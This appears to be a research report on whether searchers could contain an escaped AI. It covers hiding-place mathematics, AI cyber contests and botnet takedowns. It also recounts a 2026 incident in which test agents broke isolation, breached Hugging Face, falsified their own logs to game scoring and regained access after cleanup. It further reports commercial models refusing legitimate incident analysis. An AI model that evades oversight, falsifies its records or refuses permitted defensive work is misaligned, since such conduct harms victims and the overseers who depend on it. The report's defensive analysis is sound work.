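An escaped AI is an attacker when it breaks into a server to get hardware, but once a copy is running there and people start looking for it, the copy has to defend what it took. It needs to keep the machine, stay connected and remain hidden, while the searchers choose when and where to look. Many people think AI favors attackers, because an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to guard them all. If they are right, that advantage would pass to the searchers once the search begins.

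Staying hidden requires more consistency than breaking in. An attacker who fails a hundred times can still succeed on the next try, and most of the hacking tests described above reward such persistence, but a hidden copy has to avoid mistakes every day. If searchers have a 5 percent chance of finding it on any given day, it has about a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 days and a 1 percent chance of lasting 90. A tool that made everyone better at breaking in could therefore leave hidden copies no safer than before.

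The longer a copy of the AI runs, the more likely searchers are to find it, but only if somebody examines the machine it runs on. Otherwise, the daily chance of discovery is zero. A copy also doesn't have to last 90 days if it can make a replacement in one day.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The offense-defense balance compares the effort an attacker needs to succeed with the effort a defender needs to stop it. Scholars of war first used the idea to describe how easily one country could capture another's territory. Some express it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is three to one. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that a fixed ratio implies $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and argues that the ratio can change as both sides spend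 more.

Their simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. If it can afford only half the wall, an invader can go around the end. If it can afford the whole wall, the invader can't, so doubling the budget more than doubles the protection.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to unknown flaws in software. Suppose a program contains N flaws, an attacker finds A of them, and a defender finds and fixes D of them, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws it found that the defender missed, which average A × (N − D) / N. If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds eight, the average falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

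When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two sides that have each found only a few flaws have rarely found the same ones. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws remain that it hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort from both sides, so the same tool can favor attackers in one decade and defenders in the next.

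An article in War on the Rocks describes the far end of the curve, where the defender has found every flaw and the attacker has none left to exploit. But software companies keep writing new code, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

### Hiding places instead of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not discuss escaped AIs, but their formula also works for a search if hiding places, such as rented accounts, hacked servers and machines in private offices, replace the flaws. The escaped AI puts copies of itself in some of these places, and the searchers examine some of them. The AI takes the attacker's place in the formula because it is looking for a gap in the searchers' coverage.

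The table below is based on the assumptions that there are 100 hiding places, each place holds at most one copy of the AI, both sides choose places at random, and searchers always find a copy when they examine its hiding place.

| Places with a copy | Places the searchers examine | Copies they miss, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

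If both sides start from a low level, better AI first increases the number of surviving copies, then reduces it. The searchers can contain the AI well before they can eradicate it. If they examine 90 of the 100 places, they remove nine-tenths of the copies. Even if they examine 99, they miss one copy on average, which is enough for the AI to persist like the endemic virus Segerie describes.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee their pattern, and a search only partly meets them. One condition is that thorough coverage of any single point stops an attack there. For a search, this means a provider who examines an account closely must be able to recognize the AI behind it. The provider may not be able to if the account looks like it belongs to one of the thousands of small companies that use AI.

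Searchers must also be able to cover every place the AI could be. They might manage this for the most powerful chips, which are mostly in large datacenters with known owners. They could hardly check every gaming computer in the world, let alone every unplugged drive. So as AI improves on both sides, searchers might clear the big datacenters and still leave smaller models running on home computers.

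The third condition, that gaps exist at lower levels of investment, holds for searches today. The last, that a single gap matters, holds for eradication but not for containment.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defense as an example of a contest that probably never turns in the defender's favor. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't surround itself with enough interceptors to stop every missile. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the ship doubles its interceptors, twice as many missiles hit the ship. Searching for an AI is similar when searchers pursue individual copies with an imperfect detector. If they check every copy twice, and each check has an independent 80 percent chance of catching it, 4 percent survive, which is 4 copies out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000. If cheaper AI multiplied copies and checks equally, more copies would survive. An AI that raised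 the chance per check to 95 percent would cut the number of survivors to between two and three in 1,000, so the quality of the detector matters more here than the number of checks.

The result also depends on how similar the two sides are. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that highly optimized tools may overlap more than people do. A searcher that is a copy of the escaped model might likewise think of the same hiding places, and the fugitive can't use a place that neither of them thinks of. Shared blind spots are still a worry with traces, though, because the searcher may overlook the same careless habits that the fugitive failed to notice in itself.

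These models treat a conflict as a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that further rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Their guess is less likely to hold for searching than for defending a wall, since a copy can move into a place that the searchers have just finished checking. However, they also mention Jon Lindsay's suggestion that the effort needed to stay anonymous and the effort needed to unmask an attacker may scale in a way that ultimately favors defenders. If he is right, an escaped AI becomes easier to trace as it grows, which is what Ngo expected.

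The forum essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects to assigning an offense-defense balance to a technology at all. It argues that the effects of any balance depend largely on strategy and geopolitics, though it grants that some work on defensive technology is promising for AI and especially for biology. The essay is about peace between states, but the search for an AI evading shutdown also depends on strategy and geopolitics. Two countries with identical detection software would get very different results if one shared its hosting records and the other refused.

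### What each side has in its favor

The escaped AI can choose its hiding place after seeing where searchers usually look. It doesn't have to answer to customers or judges, and it needs only one country, provider or careless computer owner to give it a place to run. The encryption that protects private messages also hides traffic between the AI's copies.

A fugitive AI lacks an advantage that attackers normally have. Attackers can use unreliable AI tools because a failed attempt usually does them little harm, while a company's security team gets into trouble if its software shuts down the wrong server. Unreliability is dangerous for a fugitive, because a copy that botches a payment or starts a huge file transfer at the wrong moment may expose itself and perhaps other copies.

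Searchers have far more computing power than an escaped model, and they can get hosting and payment records by request or court order. They may also have a copy of the model, from its developer or a public download, which they can run in a laboratory to watch how it tries to hide and look for inputs that confuse or stop it. If they find a pattern, they can use it against every copy that behaves the same way. This is harder with an unknown model, because the searchers would have only brief contact with it before it moved on. A capable model might also vary its behavior, and nobody yet knows whether such systems have lasting patterns that identify them.

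Searchers also face many false alarms, because the copies are rare. Suppose 100 of a million rented servers run a copy of the AI, and an AI detector catches 99 percent of the copies but wrongly flags one ordinary server in a thousand. It would find 99 copies and flag about 1,000 ordinary servers, so more than nine in ten alerts would be false. AI could help a great deal with checking the alerts, but a provider still needs to be fairly sure before it cuts off a paying customer.

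Searchers can sometimes find well-hidden machines without AI. Tor, a volunteer network that passes traffic through several encrypted relays, lets people run servers at secret locations. The researcher Brian Levine has estimated that someone who spent about $80,000 a month on relays would have a 90 percent chance of locating a given hidden server within a month. A police force could afford that for an important target. But the estimate assumes that the searchers already know which hidden server they want to find, and if they are looking for an escaped AI, they might not know that its server exists.

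### Contests between AI teams

The most direct way to compare AI attackers with AI defenders is to have them compete. In an attack-and-defense contest, each team tries to fix the security flaws in its own machines while breaking into its opponent's.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used contests between AI agents to test the claim that AI favors attackers. Defending agents patched flaws in 54.3 percent of cases, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 percent. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear about 2 percent of the time.

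The defenders' lead disappeared once the study counted operational constraints, such as the need to keep services running. The two percentages also measure different achievements, because an attacker succeeds by getting in once, while a defender who fixes one flaw may have left another open. The study also notes that when nobody broke into a machine, its scoring doesn't show whether the attacker failed to find the flaw or found it and failed to use it. Researchers would need machines with a complete list of known flaws to tell these apart.

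*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) set AI models against each other. One team used alias1, a model specialized for security work, and its opponents used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Each match lasted 20 minutes and covered ten machines running different kinds of service. Most results were ties, and all the models showed limited performance. The ties could mean that the defenders were good, but they could just as easily mean that the attackers were too slow for a 20-minute match. These models are now old, and attackers have improved a great deal since.

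Neither contest includes a search, because each defender knows which machines it must protect and fully controls them. The results are relevant to an escaped AI's chances of taking its next server, and so to how fast it can replace lost copies, but they do not show how long a copy would last on a server it already has. The *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiments come closer to measuring this, but there too the defenders were watching their own networks.

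A contest about searching would need different rules. One team would place copies of an AI on some of several thousand machines, most of them doing ordinary work, and the other would try to find the copies without disturbing the other machines. The teams would be scored on how long removal took and how many machines without copies were shut down.

### Finding and fixing flaws by machine

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated defense on a much larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. In 2025, AI systems examined 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted flaws. Without human help, the systems found 86 percent of these flaws and patched 68 percent. Each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $152, while doing this work by hand typically takes days and costs thousands of dollars.

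Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula can be used to estimate how much an attacker gains when the defender finds 86 percent of the flaws but fixes only 68 percent. Suppose the attacker's tools also find 86 percent, independently of the defender's. The attacker could then use about 28 percent of the flaws, compared with about 12 percent if the defender had fixed everything it found. The true figure would probably be lower, because similar tools tend to find the same flaws. Still, an attacker only has to find a flaw and work out how to use it, while a defender has to write a fix that doesn't break the program.

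A fix protects a machine only after someone installs it. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that finds flaws and writes patches, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. But Verizon reported in 2024 that organizations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, while attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. A hospital can't switch off its medical systems whenever a patch arrives. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but not the installation of fixes, machines will stay vulnerable for longer relative to the speed of attacks, and an escaped AI will have more machines it can move to.

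DARPA's results are still encouraging for those who search. Finding a flaw in 54 million lines of code is a bit like finding a suspicious account in a provider's records, because the material is enormous and the target is rare. AI can now do that kind of reading cheaply. But a flaw stays where it is and doesn't disguise itself, so a detector that finds 86 percent of planted flaws might do much worse against an AI that studies the detector and changes its behavior.

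### Four layers of defense

Researchers sort defenses against AI agents that can hack by themselves for weeks or months into four layers: delay, defend, detect and disrupt. Only the last two involve searching. Many measures in all four layers are still untested against agents this capable.

Delay means keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. One example is a cap on how much data can leave a datacenter. The weights of leading models often take up terabytes, so a strict cap could stretch a theft from days to months or longer, and by then the developer may have replaced the model with a better one. Delay helps the searchers indirectly by giving them more time to prepare.

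The "defend" layer makes targets harder to attack, for instance by finding and patching flaws. It includes the AI Cyber Challenge and most of the AI contests. Defense leaves an escaped AI with less hardware to steal, but doesn't stop it from renting servers.

Detection depends heavily on where the model is running. If hackers use a model through a company's servers, the company can watch them. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed was probably sponsored by the Chinese state was using its AI against about 30 organizations, and it dealt with the accounts in roughly ten days. If a model runs on hardware it controls, searchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as unusual purchases of computing power or odd payment patterns, and no single company may see enough of these to understand what is happening.

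Decoys could help the searchers. In experiments by Singer and colleagues, AI attackers spent about 90 percent of their commands on fake resources that defenders had set up. But decoys only catch an AI that is looking for new machines, so they work best against a population of copies that is trying to grow. A copy that just keeps paying rent on the machine it already uses would never touch one.

Defenders disrupt an escaped AI by closing its accounts, cutting its network connections or switching off its machines. Better detection makes this faster. It also reduces the harm to other people, because searchers who can pinpoint a copy can use narrower measures than searchers who know only which datacenter it is in.

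The balance across these layers may well favor attackers for some years and defenders later. Attackers can adopt new tools quickly, while guarding everything with AI is expensive, and small organizations struggle to follow even today's best practices. Steady pressure might keep the number of escaped AIs low, much as police and security companies limit ordinary cybercrime without ending it. This containment could fail if AI systems learned to improve themselves with little computing power as they worked, because they would no longer need a company-sized datacenter to keep up. It could also fail if a corrupt official or a hostile government sheltered the machines, because the AI would then hardly need to hide and better search tools would make little difference.

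### Amodei's botnet forecast

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, partly in response to the July attack on Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

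The forecast covers the period from March to September 2027. It expresses a worry about what a swarm could do, and in that passage Amodei did not say how likely this was or how strong he expected defenders to be by then. He runs a company with access to unreleased models, so his view is informative, but he was also arguing for a policy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

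Within days, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that some experts thought such a botnet might not be feasible. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told Gulf News that the July attack was an example of negligence, not of a highly capable AI going rogue. Like Misra's objection to the word "rogue", his point is about what caused the attack, not how hard a similar swarm would be to remove.

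Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, thinks an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon. He said his view would change somewhat if there were even theoretical evidence that one of these models could copy itself onto other systems. Palisade had published such evidence four months earlier, at least for small open-weight models on easy targets. Thickstun also argued that few places can host the best models. That argument is stronger against Amodei's forecast than against the escape of a single copy, because taking over the internet would require a great many copies or a lot of work from each.

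International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that security experts also point to the internet's fragmented infrastructure, because thousands of separate networks with different software are hard to capture all at once. But according to the article, an AI wouldn't need to control them all to be dangerous, since disrupting a few widely used providers could affect banking, aviation, cloud services and business communications. In 2024, a single faulty software update grounded flights around the world. Fragmentation is therefore a good reason to doubt a complete takeover but a weaker reason to doubt the damage estimate.

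Amodei's forecast matters for shutdown evasion mainly because it describes the botnet as "persistent". Many botnets consist largely of home routers, cameras and similar devices, which are far too weak to run a large model. A swarm would have to run the model on far fewer, more powerful servers and send orders to the other devices. Searchers could concentrate on those servers, which need expensive chips and have to keep communicating. If they found them all, the botnet would lose the model directing it, although the hijacked devices would stay infected until somebody cleaned them. Large botnets have survived for years despite police action, even without AI to repair them. But nobody has tested whether an AI could keep the servers behind such a network hidden while using them to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would prompt an intense search.

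Fear of a swarm can also mislead the searchers. In November 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence, although Mullin himself was 98 percent certain they were not cyberattacks. The known causes, according to International Business Times UK, were trouble with a router installation at the aviation authority, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

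## Whether defenders get AI tools in time: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Better tools for finding an AI help only if defenders have them and can use them when an attack comes. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, defenders used AI against AI agents that no person was directing. The victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators all published detailed accounts.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing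 important to their conclusions.

The investigators read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face, which could see only the agents' actions, had inferred that they wanted to steal the answers. An outside defender can evidently misjudge an AI's motive even after working out what it did.

### When the attack began and ended

The attack has three possible starting dates. OpenAI's technical report gives July 8, when the agents reached the public internet. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, starts at 02:28 UTC on July 9, with the earliest action the company could recover from records on an outside machine the agents were using as a base. The third possible date is July 11, when the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems.

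The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, about four and a half days after the first recovered action. About two and a half days of the attack took place inside Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring flags the test agents, and staff let the test continue |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
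| July 12 | Many of the agents stop running, for unknown reasons |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags agents in its own systems, and staff start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
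| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the main model involved |

Most of the conflicting dates in the press come from mixing up these events. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the attack as taking place over a weekend, which fits its busiest part. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions took place on Saturday and Sunday, July 11 and 12. The Stack dates the breach to the week beginning July 13, but that was when Hugging Face detected it. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* places the first detection in the same week as OpenAI's announcement, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public by then. It also describes tens of thousands of AIs attacking, whereas Hugging Face had reported tens of thousands of automated actions.

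Hugging Face ended the attack by locking out OpenAI's models, although Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, lists July 13 as the day the models ended it. By then the attacker was much weaker. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including all the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12. They think some external process probably killed these agents, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents could still do harm, and they downloaded private source code early on July 13. Even so, Hugging Face's success in removing them is weak evidence of how it would have fared against all 700.

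### Alerts that nobody acted on

Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of AI. It uses a language model to pick out likely attacks from the daily noise of security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that links between several alerts exposed the intrusion. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday, so it probably noticed them that day or shortly before, about two days after they got in.

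Hugging Face could have noticed the attack sooner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of its security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nothing connected them or raised their priority in time. The two accounts are compatible if the AI connected the alerts late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend warnings had not always reached staff that quickly.

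The agents took so many actions that the important alerts were harder to spot. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that most of the agents' actions led nowhere, and that the few successful ones were hidden among thousands of failures. An AI can fail so often that its failures help hide its successes, even though a clumsy attacker is usually easier to detect.

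OpenAI had more warning than Hugging Face but made less use of it. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test, but the person on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff found that the agents had taken it over. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests two days later. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders had not understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

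OpenAI also believes that the safeguards around its commercial products, which were not used in the tests, would have recognized the agents' behavior as unsafe. If that judgment, made after the event, is right, OpenAI already had a tool that could have caught its agents. A better detector would not have helped on June 27 either, since the existing one worked and a person decided to continue.

### American models refuse, and a Chinese model does the analysis

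After finding the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruding agents had touched so that it could revoke the right passwords and keys. This meant going through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face says it used AI agents to do this in hours, when it would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried sending the records to leading American models through their ordinary commercial services, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The records contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, an explanation noze also gives. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

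Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the encrypted material the agents had left behind. It also helped to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. After decoding the records, Hugging Face found four times as many secrets as a simple search had found. Without the decoding, it might have left many stolen keys working.

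Some press accounts overstate GLM-5.2's role. The Los Angeles Times reported that Hugging Face used it to defend itself against the attack, but Hugging Face credits it with analyzing the attack, which the company's alert-sorting system had already detected. Much of what GLM-5.2 read came from records that Hugging Face recovered from the agents' outside base while it was already expelling the agents. The refusals therefore probably delayed Hugging Face's understanding of the attack more than they delayed the lockout. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure how many hours of delay they caused.

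In a longer pursuit, the same delay could matter more. If searchers have to understand how one copy of an escaped AI hides before they can find the others, those copies can move while refusals hold up the search. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house before an incident. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence inside the organization.

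Open-weight models are hard to contain because no one controls them centrally. In this attack, that helped the defenders, because no company could refuse to let Hugging Face use one.

### How the defenders traced the agents to OpenAI

When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it knew an AI system had carried it out but not which model the system used. It could not say whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one.

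OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to July 16, but OpenAI's later report gives July 17.) On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert, about agents moving through its internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two that the attacker had stolen. It had also found, in its own evidence, the address of one of OpenAI's internal services and an outside account that both companies had seen the agents use.

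The tracing took a week from the lockout and succeeded because Hugging Face and OpenAI compared notes. Neither could easily have done it alone, since Hugging Face had an address that pointed toward OpenAI but couldn't see inside OpenAI's systems, while OpenAI had the stolen credentials but didn't know where they had been used.

The companies were also on good terms. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A foreign developer under suspicion might not volunteer its files, and a developer whose model had been stolen might have no useful files.

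Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward. OpenAI mentions no police contribution in its account of how the two investigations came together.

### Agents on the developer's own hardware

The models behind the attack ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but it couldn't stop them from running. OpenAI could stop them without asking a court or a hosting provider, and it started doing so about five and a half hours after the alert on July 19. The case therefore tested how well defenders detect and trace an AI, but not whether they could take down one that had escaped. If the agents had been running on rented or stolen machines in several countries,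 the search for them would only have begun with the discovery on July 20.

The agents weren't trying to survive, either. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its password no longer worked. An AI that expected a takedown would presumably have prepared other hiding places.

The agents did show some of the skills that evasion would need. They switched to new channels when defenders blocked the old ones, and rebuilt their tools each time a temporary machine wiped them. According to noze, they installed self-restarting software on eleven of Hugging Face's machines, though this was a set of tools and not a copy of the model. They also learned to falsify the records of their own actions to try to fool the test's scoring. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about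 7 percent of the records they examined, all on a small scale. Investigators who have to rely on an AI's own logs might miss whatever it changed.

OpenAI struggled to clean up completely even on its own hardware. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal service. In the 5.5 hours before staff began stopping the tests, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had detected them. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. They later found another version in light use and shut it down on July 29. Searchers on strangers' machines would probably miss more, because they would have no list of what should be running there.

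### The Medicare delay

Another incident took OpenAI much longer to discover. On June 18, 2026, its agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this only in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the access. Unless Australian officials had noticed it themselves, they had no reason to investigate before then.

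This was a break-in, not an escape, but a similar delay would be very dangerous if copies of an AI were spreading. At the rate in the earlier example, where each copy makes another every five days, a single copy left alone for six weeks would become 256.

The last part of the delay also had nothing to do with detection. OpenAI reported the access at least ten days, and perhaps as many as forty, after learning of it. It may have spent some of that time establishing what had happened, but faster search tools could not have helped a government that didn't know it needed to search.

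Hugging Face found the July intruders itself, within days, and its announcement led OpenAI to contact the company. In the Medicare case, the developer noticed first and gave the warning. A victim with good monitoring can start a search while the developer is still unaware, which is a strong reason to give AI tools to possible victims as well as to developers.

### Programs for vetted defenders

AI companies can't fix the refusals by loosening their safeguards for everyone, because attackers would get the same help. A request to explain attack code looks much the same whoever sends it. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing instead give stronger models to defenders the companies have vetted. Hugging Face says it was using ordinary commercial services when the models refused, and it has passed its complaint on to their providers.

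There has been some progress since July, at least for defenders inside such programs. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it planned to widen access through Daybreak and introduce less restrictive safeguards for cybersecurity work. The public version of Astra still refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, so a company that first looks for help on the day of an attack will probably have the same problem Hugging Face did.

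A hosting provider would need to join well before it suspected that an escaped AI was on its servers. Many small providers may never apply, because preparing for an escaped AI is hard to justify when they already have to deal with ordinary fraud and unpaid bills. AI companies could offer emergency approval, but they would have to check applicants quickly, and a criminal could pretend to be the victim of an attack.

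Vetted access also doesn't solve the evidence problem if the model runs on the AI company's computers, because the defender has to send stolen passwords and internal records to another firm. In July, that firm might have been OpenAI, whose agents were the attackers. Sending OpenAI the evidence might have helped trace the attack faster, but a victim could reasonably prefer not to give evidence to a company that might turn out to be responsible.

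### Defenders with fewer resources

Hugging Face was unusually well equipped for a victim because it is an AI company with its own powerful chips and staff who know how to run a large model on them. A small hosting company may have one person who handles both security and customer emails.

In the comments below Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for a victim without an expensive server. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this work without costing a fortune. If that is right, hardware need not be a great obstacle. Expertise may be harder to get, and a third reader asked how Hugging Face's staff had learned to do this work.

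Wijk and colleagues estimate that their outside investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided free. They had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A victim mostly needs to know which systems and passwords to replace, and finding that out should cost far less than studying the reasoning of more than a thousand agents. But the victim will still need somebody who can tell when the AI's answer is wrong.

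Organizations are also slow to install fixes, as Verizon's figures showed, and even Hugging Face had left some familiar weaknesses unfixed. Noze reports that the company blocked one well-known route to its cloud passwords only after the attack.

These incidents provide less evidence about public bodies and police. The Medicare case shows that a public system can be exposed for weeks before its government gets a report, but it doesn't show what tools the system's staff had. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini on its part in the July case. Neither incident shows how long a typical police force takes to buy an AI tool, train its officers and get permission to use it on evidence.

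A small share of slow defenders can keep an AI's population growing even when most defenders remove copies quickly. Suppose 90 percent of hosts remove a copy in two days, while the other 10 percent take sixty. If copies land on hosts at random, the average removal time is 7.8 days. If each copy makes a new one every five days, the reproduction number is about 1.6 and the population grows.

Suppose that excellent AI tools let the fast hosts remove copies in one hour. The average removal time falls only to about six days, and the reproduction number is still about 1.2. If the tools go to the slow hosts instead and cut their removal time from sixty days to twenty, the average falls to 3.8 days and the reproduction number to about 0.8, so the population shrinks. An AI that could tell which hosts were slow would do better in both cases, since it wouldn't choose hosts at random. A government that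 sets a relative threshold by the performance of companies like Hugging Face would therefore set it too high.

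## How well takedowns work and who may order them

Police and security companies have spent years attacking botnets and other criminal services that run on many machines in many countries. No police force has yet had to remove an escaped AI from strangers' computers, so those operations are the closest available evidence on how long a takedown takes to prepare, how much it disables and how soon the target comes back.

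### Four operations against criminal networks

The operators of the Emotet botnet infected computers through email attachments and sold other criminals access to them. In January 2021, after about two years of preparation, authorities in eight countries took over the several hundred servers that controlled the botnet. Police then used captured servers to send the infected computers a file that removed Emotet that April. By November Emotet was spreading again, because the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, had started installing it on machines they controlled.

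The FBI led the operation against Qakbot in August 2023, with partners in six European countries. It redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and told the infected computers to download an uninstaller. US authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests. Microsoft noticed a new Qakbot campaign that December. When the US Justice Department charged the alleged leader in 2025, it said his group had continued attacking companies by other methods after losing the botnet.

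Lumma was a subscription service for stealing passwords. In May 2025, Microsoft obtained a US court order to seize or block about 2,300 web addresses that Lumma used, while Europol and a Japanese cybercrime center helped suspend servers in their regions. The Justice Department seized two addresses where subscribers logged in. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those a day later. But the security company Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity was close to its earlier level by June and July.

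Operation Endgame is a series of joint police actions, coordinated by Europol, that began in May 2024. In the November 2025 phase, police disrupted more than a thousand servers behind three criminal tools and arrested a suspect in Greece.

| Target | Reported size | What authorities disabled | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | Over 1.6 million computers in about nine months | Several hundred control servers | About ten months |
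| Qakbot, August 2023 | Over 700,000 computers | Control servers, and the malware on many victims' machines | Under four months |
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 394,000 computers in two months | About 2,300 web addresses | Weeks |
| Operation Endgame, November 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of computers | 1,025 servers and 20 web addresses | DanaBot, a target of the May 2025 phase, took about six months |

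Authorities can disable a large network within days once they are ready. They contained these networks for weeks or months but eradicated none of the first three.

The preparation took far longer than the takedown. Investigators had to map the servers, collect evidence and get agencies in eight countries to act on the same day, because operators who lose only half their servers can rebuild from the rest. AI could greatly speed up the mapping, but it would help less with getting police and prosecutors to agree on a date.

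Waiting for a complete map would also be riskier with an escaped AI. At the growth rate in the earlier examples, one copy left alone for two months would become about 4,000. Defenders might do better to remove copies as they find them, although that would warn the rest.

### What takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services achieved

Police announce how many servers they seized, which doesn't show how much crime a takedown prevented. Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns more carefully for DDoS-for-hire services, websites that charge a fee to knock another website offline by flooding it with traffic.

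*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed USENIX Security paper, examined two waves of police seizures that began in December 2022. The researchers combined millions of attack records with data on visits to the seized websites and discussions among their users and operators. They tested whether attacks fell below the number expected from earlier trends.

Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day, and all the sites seized in the second wave returned, after a median of two days. The replacement sites got 80 to 90 percent less traffic than the seized sites had. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but the second had little measurable effect. The number of attacks stayed down for about six weeks at most.

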